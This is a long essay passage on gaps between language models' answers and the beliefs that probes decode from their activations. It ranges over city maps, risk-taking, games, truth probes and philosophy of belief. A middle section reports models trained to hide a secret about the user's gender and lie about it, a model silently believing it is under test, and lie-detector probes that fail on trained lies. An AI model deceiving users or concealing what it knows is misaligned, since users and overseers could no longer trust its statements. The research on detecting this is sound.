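Most answers were consistent with stored links. The clearest exceptions were in family trees, where answers to some questions shifted towards the second prompt and occasionally matched it. Models therefore seem to compute some positions in advance, although Qin and colleagues could not explain why this happens for some questions and not others.

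Qin and colleagues also used the links to produce predictable errors. Attention retrieves information through pairs of vectors. In each pair, a key determines when the model retrieves something, and a value holds what it retrieves. The researchers found a small set of pairs that led from a role to a name, and replaced the values in Alice's pairs with Daisy's. The models then contradicted themselves by still saying that Alice's daughter was Beth but now saying that Beth's mother was Daisy.

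A similar edit to distances would make a model give different distances from A to B and from B to A. Averaging the two answers would hide this contradiction.

A map made by multidimensional scaling (MDS) summarizes a model's answers, and it can be accurate even if the model stores no coordinates. Suppose five towns, A to E, lie 100 km apart on a straight road. A model could store the five positions, or it could store the four distances between neighbours and add them up when asked. Both methods would give the same ten distances and so the same map, but an edit would affect them differently. Moving C's stored position would change only its four distances to the other towns. Lengthening the stored distance from B to C would change the six distances between A or B and C, D or E. MDS would fit either new set of distances perfectly, so only the pattern of changes would distinguish the two methods.

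Stored links could also explain a gap between the two maps. If adding up links introduces errors, a model's answers could be accurate for neighbours and poor for distant pairs, even when the probe's map looks accurate everywhere. These errors would resemble those of the people who inferred the direction to Reno from the positions of the states, and they would not require any dishonesty.

Qin and colleagues studied relations that the models had just read, each with two links and three names. They cite evidence that models store facts learned in training differently, as attributes attached to a name. Those attributes could include the coordinates of well-known cities.

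### Risk in words and in choices

The clearest case of steering affecting a model's answers and behaviour differently concerns risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added the same directions to a model's activations while it filled in two questionnaires and while it played two games. One questionnaire measured general personality, and the other asked about risky activities. In one game the model chose how many cards to turn over before risking a loss, and in the other it chose how far to pump up a balloon. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

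The researchers built the directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups. The table gives median effects in units of the typical spread among random directions. An effect had to exceed 3.5 to count.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take risks in the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
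| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Pushing the models' activations along directions derived from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves, but it did not change their choices by enough to count in any of 40 tests. Directions derived from the models' own choices produced nearly the opposite pattern. Pushing harder did not remove this difference.

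Only the directions built from instructions seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on choices came from shortcuts such as "choose a larger number". After Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 such shortcuts, these directions kept 32% of their effect on choices, compared with 74% for the directions built from choices.

The directions that moved choices were nearly at right angles to those that moved self-reports, as unrelated directions usually are in a space with thousands of dimensions. Directions that moved the same kind of output were much better aligned, so the method could have found a strong shared direction if one existed. Removing what the choice and self-report directions had in common left 92–102% of their effects. The separation was less complete later in the model's processing. When the researchers removed the directions from the activations throughout processing, the effects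 fell much more, possibly because choices and ratings depend on the same mechanism for producing a number.

Kocielnik and colleagues combined an activation direction that affects a model's choices with one that affects its self-reports. Choices and self-reports then moved together in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report direction, the two moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could then describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk. The researchers' edit caused this contradiction, so a mismatch between a model's words and choices need not reflect any motive.

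The study suggests that these models have no single attitude to risk that a questionnaire could reveal. Their choices don't reveal one either, because the directions built from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. Each choice was a single decision, and in a longer task the models' words and actions might agree more closely or less closely.

### Good estimates and poor play

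In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied games in which a player must estimate something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or card. They used Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B. Just before the model chose its move, a linear probe estimated the hidden fact from the model's activations. Separately, they gave the model the same information and asked for its own estimate. They call the probe's estimates internal beliefs, but stress that the term does not imply that the model uses them.

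The decoded estimates were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in a guessing game, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on examples with the right answers (2,600 for the simplest games), while the model was given none. The probe's accuracy did not come only from this training, though. A similar predictor trained on the information in the prompt did almost as well for an opponent's strategy, which is close to counting past moves, but stayed near chance for a game's equilibrium, which takes more calculation.

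An accurate estimate of what the opponent will do should change how a player acts. Suppose move A scores 8 points if the opponent also plays A and 2 otherwise, while move B scores 4 if the opponent plays A and 6 otherwise. If the chance that the opponent plays A is $q$, then A scores $2+6q$ on average and B scores $6-2q$, so A is better whenever $q$ is above 0.5. A model with a decoded estimate of 0.7 and a stated estimate of 0.4 should choose A if it acts on the decoded estimate and B if it acts on the stated one.

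In about 95% of two-player games of this kind, choosing the best move according to the decoded estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, this would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement. The models' stated estimates were less accurate but would also have allowed better play than the models achieved, so the models made poor use of both sources.

Steering confirmed that the link between the model's internal estimates and its choices was weak. The researchers pushed activations towards a different estimate of the opponent's strategy and checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when that estimate was true. The choices moved closer in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. For gpt-oss in a poker game, and for the secret word, the result was close to chance. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt affected choices more than steering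 did but did not reliably improve payoffs.

The weak effect doesn't show exactly where the failure occurs. Sobotka and colleagues note that the model may use a richer representation that includes the probe's direction as only one part. Even so, information that would have improved the model's play was available in a simple form when it chose.

Some of the bad choices came from a bias toward the letter A. The models often gave the best move according to the decoded estimate a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Rearranging the labels showed that the models preferred the letter A itself, not whichever option was listed first. Stating the estimate in the prompt reduced this bias somewhat. Like Qwen3-0.6B's unbroken run of YES answers, the bias is a problem with the answer format, and it can make a model appear to ignore what its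 activations contain.

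## When a disagreement is evidence of dishonesty

To lie, in the ordinary sense, is to assert something one believes is false in order to mislead someone. A gap between a model's answer and its activations doesn't prove that the model believes the answer is false or that it intends to mislead. For example, a model that picks a poor move because it is biased towards the letter A is making a mistake rather than lying, even if its activations contain a good reason to pick B.

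In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the problem of identifying a model's beliefs with someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he believes the opposite. Similarly, a probe might decode the right distance between two cities from a model that consistently acts on the wrong one.

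A model can also say something false without intending to deceive. When a user asks it to play a flat-earther, it says that the Earth is flat, but the user knows it is a performance. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) still count this as lying, because readers see the same falsehood whatever produced it. A model can also leave something out without asserting anything false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate activations into text. They report that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed that it was in a test and did not say so. That is a gap between what Claude believed and what it said, but it would be a lie only if Claude had denied the belief.

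Intent is hard to measure, so many researchers leave it out of their definition of lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as any false statement that the model believes to be false, though they note that everyday usage usually also requires an intent to deceive. Others supply the intent by instructing the model to deceive. The dataset Liars' Bench, as described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), labels a reply a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. This rule compares the model's answers with and without the instructions, and does not use its activations.

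### Confident and unsure disagreements

Liu and colleagues made the first careful attempt to sort disagreements between answers and probes. For each question, they compared the probability a probe gave to the right answer with the probability the model gave it when asked. They called a case deception if the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and confabulation if one was confident and the other unsure. They used "heterogeneity" to mean that the model and the probe each did better on different questions.

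Confabulation and heterogeneity accounted for far more of the disagreement than deception did, and the results showed no distinct cluster of deceptive cases. Deception should have made up a large share if models often hid what they knew. The label "deception" also describes only how confident the model's answer and the probe were, so it can apply to a model that is simply mistaken. For example, a model that has learned a popular misconception can be confidently wrong about it, while a probe trained on correct labels gets it right.

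The probes were more accurate than the answers mainly because they were better calibrated: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no questions, the model and the probe are both confidently right on 45, both confidently wrong on 5 and both unsure on 50. If the model gets 25 of the unsure ones right and the probe gets 30, their accuracies are 70% and 75%. The probe is never confidently right where the model is confidently wrong, so the gap doesn't show that the model was hiding the answers to five questions.

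The probes were better calibrated because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained the models on the same examples, the models' answers became more accurate than the probes. The models also had no evident reason to mislead anyone on these questions. The results therefore show that a model's answers and a probe can disagree without such a reason, but they provide little evidence about how often models deceive when they have one.

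### Answers ranked first and never given

Calibration can't explain every gap. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided the problem by looking only at how a model ranks different answers to the same question. If a score $S$ rates every candidate answer to question $q$, they measure the model's knowledge by

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf 1\big[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

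where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect answer $\tilde a$, and the bracket counts 1 if the correct one scores higher. A score that is overconfident but ranks the answers properly still gets full marks. The model has hidden knowledge, in their terms, if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

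Researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the true answer if it was missing. They then scored every candidate with a linear probe and with three measures based on probabilities. The best of those three measures was the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the candidate was correct.

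The probe had the highest $K$ for every model and every type of question. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than the best alternative's, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. The table gives Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
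|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Asking Gemma to check an answer drew out more of its knowledge than asking it to produce one, so part of the gap was a failure of elicitation. The probe ordered all eight pairs correctly, which counts as perfect knowledge here, but it gave its top answer a score of only 0.465, where 0.5 means an even chance of being correct. Perfect knowledge by this measure can therefore coexist with a lot of uncertainty about the answer.

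For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions, or 7.2% when they also required that the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Luck may explain some of these cases. A random ranking would put a single right answer first one time in five if a question had only four distinct wrong answers, as the Volvo question did, but almost never if it had hundreds.

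Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which seems a better description than dishonesty, since a model has no reason to conceal who makes a bus. But the company that wanted to know which city is nearer would find this failure harder to fix than a badly worded question, because repeating the question 1,000 times would not help.

The probe in this study also had an advantage, since it learned from labelled questions of the same four types. That advantage can be large. In *Structured but Silent* (October 2026), Choo, Song and colleagues had four models classify users' requests by whether they needed outside information, whether they needed calculation or reasoning, and whether they would change something in the world, as a booking does. Probes got all three labels right for 92.5–94.8% of requests, while the models themselves, given the definitions and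 four examples, did so for 54–69%.

Choo and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers on the 1,600 labelled requests they had used for the probes. The best one used only the words and letter sequences in a request, without any model's activations, and it got 86% of requests right. That is 17 to 32 percentage points better than the models' own answers, or between two-thirds and five-sixths of the probes' lead over each model's answers. Much of that lead must come from learning how the researchers apply their labels. For example, they don't count "find a hotel" as changing anything, even if the user plans to book.

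The activations contained information beyond the wording of the requests. On 220 requests with misleading words, such as a question whose answer was already in a report titled "Current Stock", the probes got 58–62% right and the text classifiers got at most 39%. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might have improved the models' answers, and that they did not test whether the models use the information the probes found.

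### What truth probes respond to

A probe for latitude and longitude covers only one topic. To detect falsehoods on any topic, researchers train truth probes, which predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann trained truth probes on LLaMA-30B with simple statements like "Tripoli is a city in Libya", then tested them on other topics and then on negated statements like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

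| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after extra training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Guessing would score about 50%. A probe that was right about 82% of the original facts and completely ignored "doesn't" would score about 18% on the negated ones, because negation reverses which verdicts are correct. The actual scores were between 18% and 50%, which suggests that the probes partly ignored the negation. Extra training on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements from the other topic helped only a little.

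Levinstein and Herrmann had no more success with a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives them, training minimises

$$(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. A probe that tracks truth would make both terms small, but so would a probe that gives 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one, and that probe would be right only about half the time. Two of the three probes they describe in detail had learned almost exactly this, and accuracy with this method never rose above 57%.

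They argue that more training data would not solve the problem. Researchers can train truth probes only on statements whose truth they agree on, and among those, the true statements are nearly the same as the ones that are widely believed or appear in textbooks. A probe could learn any of these properties and score equally well. The difference matters for maps, because a probe that learned what most people believe would put Reno northeast of San Diego, when it is actually northwest.

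Later researchers added negated statements to the training data, but the probes still had other weaknesses. Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier probes on replies from models that played 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They used only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant in all five attempts, and treated those answers as its "default belief". The table gives results for four of the earlier probes and a new one on Llama-3.3-70B. Each score is the chance that the probe rates a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

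| What the probe learned from | True answer from assistant, false from character | Both answers in character's conversation | False answer follows instructions, true one doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
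| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The good scores in the first column mean little, because a probe could get them by detecting whether the prompt described a character. When both answers followed the same prompt, two of the probes did worse than guessing. For the last column, the researchers asked for a sum in square brackets and compared the right number in round brackets with a wrong number in square brackets. The earlier probes nearly always rated the wrong number as more truthful, apparently because it followed the instructions. Such probes might also make a model look dishonest if it gave a correct distance in miles when asked for kilometres.

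The new probe did well partly because its training data included questions with instructions to answer wrongly, which separated truthful answers from obedient ones. It may have other weaknesses that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed this test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

A probe for intent would help with the other half of the definition. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on a model that stated facts while pretending to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and concludes that such probes detect intent more than content. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a similar probe, and its score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 once the prompt no longer revealed the answer, so it may have been detecting the instruction to deceive rather than the intent.

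### Models instructed or trained to lie

Lies that a model is instructed to tell are convenient for research, but a company should worry more about a model that has learned in training to hide something. Such models are hard to build for a test. If a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe it, or may just repeat the sentence without believing it. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examined seven existing families of models trained to behave deceptively and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

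They therefore trained 13 models and checked what each one believed. Some had learned that the user was a woman and that they should deny knowing the user's gender. When asked, such a model wrote in its private reasoning that it knew, then told the user that it had no information. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form, *allée*. Across similar indirect tasks, the models built on the newer of two base models acted on the secret 78% of the time. This is good evidence that they held the belief, because they used it in tasks that did not ask about it.

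The researchers then tried several lie detectors. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it passes.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

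When 31 models were instructed to lie, the detectors worked better on the more capable ones, but they largely failed on lies that models had been trained to tell. Training itself seems to cause the "Did you lie?" probe to fail, because the probe scored 0.85 when the researchers gave a model the secret about gender through an instruction rather than through training.

Part of the drop comes from the cut-off, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. When a trained lie was paired with an honest reply, both probes still scored the lie higher about 75% of the time. The scores contained more information than the verdicts, as with Qwen3-0.6B's answers to the logic questions.

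Another language model that read the private reasoning did best, at 0.82. This score overstates how well the method works in general, because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning. Laboratories can't count on beliefs being visible there, since newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore made monitoring through activations a priority, and Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying such monitors has become more urgent.

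### A hotel that seems too close

Suppose a hotel in town H uses a language model to answer guests' questions. Four other towns, N, E, S and W, lie 40 km north, east, south and west of H, so neighbouring ones are about 57 km apart and opposite ones 80 km. The model gives the distances between these four towns correctly but tells guests that each is only 28 km from H. A probe, which we assume for now is accurate, places each town 40 km from H.

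The usual ways of comparing maps would miss this, as with the four towns whose diagonals were too long. The distances keep the same order, so their rank correlation with the true distances is 1. Classical MDS gives two eigenvalues of 3,200 and one of −653, and it recovers the true map after discarding the negative one.

The stated distances also can't be driving distances. The model puts N and S 80 km apart, but by its own figures the trip through H is only 56 km. This inconsistency shows that something is wrong with the answers, but it is weak evidence of lying. A bad question could cause it, and a dishonest model could have moved H elsewhere on the map and kept all the distances consistent.

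To find the cause, a researcher has to change the circumstances and see which changes affect the answers. One innocent explanation is word order. If guests always ask "How far is H from N?", the model may give low figures whenever H comes first. The table shows the distance from H to N that each explanation predicts.

| Who is asking | Town named first | Lie | Word order | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
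| Guest choosing a hotel | H | 28 km | 28 km | Varies around 40 km |
| Guest choosing a hotel | N | 28 km | 40 km | Varies around 40 km |
| Hotel's driver, planning fuel | H | 40 km | 28 km | Varies around 40 km |
| Customer of a rival hotel that also uses the model | H | 40 km or more | 28 km | Varies around 40 km |

If the disagreement is a lie, it should depend on whether the model has a reason to mislead. It should appear when long trips might put off a guest, disappear when the hotel needs the true figure, and perhaps reverse when a rival would benefit. It should not affect the distances among the other four towns, since nobody gains from changing them. If the disagreement is a failure of elicitation, it should depend on the form of the question and not on who is asking.

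Random error should follow neither. It is also an unlikely explanation for four distances that are all too short, even in a single set of answers. If each error is equally likely to go either way, all four distances will be too short one time in 16, and this will happen twice in a row one time in 256.

The hotel's model could also follow the incentive without meaning to mislead anyone. Hotel advertisements often make attractions sound close, and a model that is told it works for a hotel may write in their style. It would then have one figure that fits advertisements and another that fits fuel planning, with no single belief about the distance. To distinguish this from lying, the researcher could invent an incentive that no advertisement would contain, such as a commission that the hotel earns only on trips to E. A lying model should then understate the distance to E and give 40 km for the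 other three, while a model imitating advertisements should still understate all four.

These tests compare the model's answers with one another, as the Liars' Bench rule does, so none of them needs the probe. The location probes tested so far are typically off by hundreds of kilometres and could not detect a difference of 12 km.

The researcher would still need evidence that the model holds the longer distance while it states the shorter one. An indirect task could provide it, as the French translation did. After the model tells a guest that N is 28 km away, the researcher could ask it to book a taxi that averages 80 km/h and arrives at 10:00. The taxi should leave at 9:39 if the trip is 28 km and at 9:30 if it is 40 km. If the model books it for 9:30, and its bookings for the other towns also match the longer distances, it is probably relying on those distances after telling guests the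 shorter ones.

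## Which of the two counts as the model's belief

Under the taxi test, the model believes a distance if it relies on that distance when it books a taxi. Not all philosophers would accept this test. Some would look for the distance in the model's internal representations, others would consider everything the model says and does, and sceptics would deny that it believes any distance.

GPT-4 once gave correct coordinates for two cities and then the wrong direction between them. Suppose a model similarly writes that San Diego is at 117° west and Reno at 120° west, then says that Reno is northeast of San Diego, although Reno is farther west by its own figures. We can compare the accounts by asking whether this model believes that Reno is west of San Diego, east of it, both or neither.

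### Belief as an internal state

According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the most common philosophical account treats belief as an attitude towards the truth of a proposition, such as "Reno is west of San Diego". Representationalists add that a believer has an internal state that represents the proposition and helps guide behaviour. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects representationalism, wrote in 2011 that most philosophers of mind probably held some form of it, as *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes.

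Researchers have a practical reason to apply this account to language models. They can learn what people believe from the bets those people prefer. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain is more likely. But as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside an open model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model, and they set four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. The examples below are mostly theirs, and the one about umbrellas is hypothetical.

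| Condition | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false | It does no better than chance on such facts |
| Coherence: its verdicts fit together and don't depend on wording | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" get the same verdict | "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" both come out true |
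| Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for every subject | One direction in the activations separates true from false for both cities and plants | The direction that marks truth for plants marks falsehood for cities |
| Use: the model relies on it | Researchers push "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends a newspaper for the rain | After the same push, the model still recommends the umbrella |

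Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because a model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a developer could train a model on false text, but reasonableness is much harder to test. The choice of questions also matters. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language would start with whether there are chairs in the room rather than with monetary policy.

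Researchers can test a probe's coherence even when nobody knows the truth. For example, a probe that assigns high probability to both "the Milky Way has an even number of stars" and "the Milky Way has an odd number of stars" is not reading a coherent belief. Accuracy and coherence still aren't enough to identify the model's belief, because a probe that tracked what most people believe could satisfy both.

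Uniformity is the least convincing condition. If a model represented truth one way for cities and another way for plants, it could still contain a lot of accurate information about both, and researchers would just need two probes. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that the condition is for researchers' benefit. They also mention weak evidence that models don't meet it: the direction that marks truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

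In the Reno case, the printed coordinates show that the model can produce both longitudes, but not that it has a state representing the claim that Reno is farther west. A person can know two phone numbers without noticing which is larger. If researchers found a state that marked the claim as true, and the model relied on it in other tasks, then on this account the model believes Reno is farther west and misstated the direction. If they found no such state, the model might believe the two longitudes but have no belief about the direction.

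The account would be hard to defend if models behaved like consistent believers on every subject but researchers with much better tools still found no state that met the conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein say that attributing beliefs would then be much less helpful. Their claim seems too strong, since researchers might still be able to use the attributions to predict what the models did.

### When a map represents the world

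A location probe estimates the positions of cities rather than classifying a sentence as true or false. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks when this kind of internal layout represents the world. On many accounts, representation is necessary but not sufficient for belief.

Williams argues that for a system's internal layout to represent the world, the system must exploit the match between them. Its processing has to respond to the relations between its internal states, and its success at some task has to depend on how closely those relations match the world. A match alone is not enough, because matches are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not represent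 the asteroids.

His main example is the rat. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In several models of how rats plan routes, the rat uses these links between cells to find the shortest path. If the links matched the real layout less well, the rat would take worse routes.

What counts as success is less obvious for a language model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that completed "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would correctly predict what people write but get the capital wrong. Williams thinks the model's training determines whether that counts as success. Pre-training rewards likely text, so "Warsaw" is a success for a base model. Human raters in post-training reward answers partly for being true, so "Warsaw" is a failure for a post-trained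 model.

Williams finds the evidence on colours and cities suggestive but incomplete. A 2021 experiment found a modest match between text-only models' activations for colour words and a map of how people perceive colour. But the models might rely only on how people use words like "turquoise" and "navy", which itself mirrors the colours. The same worry is serious for cities, because Barenholtz decoded geography from static word embeddings.

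The best evidence Williams cites that models respond to internal relations comes from questions about capitals. Adding one fixed vector to a model's activations turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and "China" into "Beijing", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. This shows that the model is sensitive to the relation between a country and its capital, but doesn't show that it is sensitive to distance. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing distance by moving cities' decoded positions. Williams objects that because their models had no post-training with human raters, the researchers should have measured whether the edits made the answers more probable rather than more accurate.

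Williams asks for an experiment that changes a layer's geometry in two ways, once to match the real world more closely and once to match word statistics more closely. Whichever change improves the model's answers more shows which match the model uses. The test needs cases where the real world and word statistics differ. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. He also wants tests of whether models respond to distances between activations at all, since sensitivity to one kind of relation doesn't establish sensitivity to another.

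Reno would be a good test case because its real position conflicts with the usual association of Nevada with the east of California. On this account, the model may use its representation of Reno's position when it writes coordinates but not when it states a direction. If correcting the internal layout also corrected the stated direction, the layout would matter for both tasks. If the answers, including the coordinates, depended only on the match to word statistics, the decoded map would not represent where Reno is, however accurate it looked. In practice, the match to word statistics may be hard to separate from the match to real positions, since most text about cities reflects where they are.

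### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Daniel Dennett and other interpretationists don't use a system's internal details to decide whether it has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that, on this view, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Schwitzgebel defends a similar view, dispositionalism, on which believing something means fitting, more or less closely, a typical pattern of things that a believer would do. According to Moore (2023) in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial because it concerns the pattern itself, while "deep" accounts identify belief with whatever causes the pattern.

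People used beliefs to explain one another's behaviour long before anyone could look inside a brain. If a woman says that Reno is west of San Diego, plans her flights accordingly and bets on it, a brain scan could hardly show that she believes the opposite. It might show something strange about how her brain produces her behaviour. The same would be true of a probe result that conflicted with everything a model said and did.

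On this account, a model can misstate what it believes, because a single answer is only a small part of its pattern of behaviour. A model that denies knowing the user's gender but writes the feminine *allée* in a French translation behaves, overall, like a system that knows. Activations can help predict what a model will do in untested circumstances, but if the prediction fails, what the model actually does determines what it believes.

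Some patterns are too mixed to support either verdict. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if their own were superior. Another of his cases is a driver who knows that a bridge is closed but sets off towards it the next morning out of habit. In *In Between* (2001), he calls such states in-between: it is not quite accurate to say that the person believes the claim, nor quite accurate to say that they don't. Philosophers still disagree about this, and in 2026 Schwitzgebel published a chapter called *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*

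To settle the Reno case, a dispositionalist would ask the model many more questions, such as whether the sun peaks later in Reno or San Diego (Reno, by about ten minutes) and whether a plane flying due south from Reno would have San Diego on its left (it would). If nearly all the answers put Reno to the west, the model believes that it is there and "northeast" was a slip. If about half do, the belief is in-between, and no probe result would make it definite.

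This approach is only useful if models' answers do form patterns. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three subjects: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social-science experiment would score higher. For every case they used 16 prompts, of which three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. If $p$ is the probability that the model says yes to a decision, they assumed that

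$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta>0$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the prompt and $z$ depends on the case. Because $\beta$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 25% chance of having the disease. If it acts on that belief, it should refuse a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, because that bet is worth taking only when the chance of illness is above 33%. It should accept the same bet if the win is raised to four points, which lowers the cut-off to 20%. It should also order a test if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, because the cut-off is again 20%.

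For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of the responses ranked the other responses correctly about 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%. The predictions stayed accurate for kinds of decisions and subjects left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the decision as a bet. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

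This is good evidence that belief can be a useful description of a capable model's behaviour, and it was obtained without examining the model's activations. However, the prompts described every case in detail, so the results don't show whether models are equally consistent about facts they learned in training, such as where Reno is.

The account may also imply that too many things have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* notes that on some versions of interpretationism, a thermometer might have beliefs and desires. Adding background conditions can exclude thermometers, but if those conditions concern how a system works inside, internal evidence matters again. In the Reno case, the pattern view would fail if no assignment of beliefs, including in-between ones, predicted the model's next answer better than a simple list of its previous answers.

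### Separate maps for separate tasks

Philosophers described a case much like Reno's long before language models existed. In *Logic for Equivocators*, David Lewis recalls that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These three claims can't all be true. Lewis explains this by saying that his beliefs were divided into fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. He believed each claim but never the contradictory combination of all three. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast–southwest.

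Philosophers, following Frank Ramsey, have often described belief as a map by which a person steers. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, compares a fragmented mind to an atlas. On Egan's account, Lewis had two maps, each consistent, and used one on Nassau Street and the other by the railway. A single map with a contradiction on it would not explain his behaviour, because he never acted as if he thought Princeton's layout was geometrically impossible.

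Egan also describes a woman who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Similarly, Gemma almost never produced the right answer to the question about the Volvo bus but accepted it when asked to check it.

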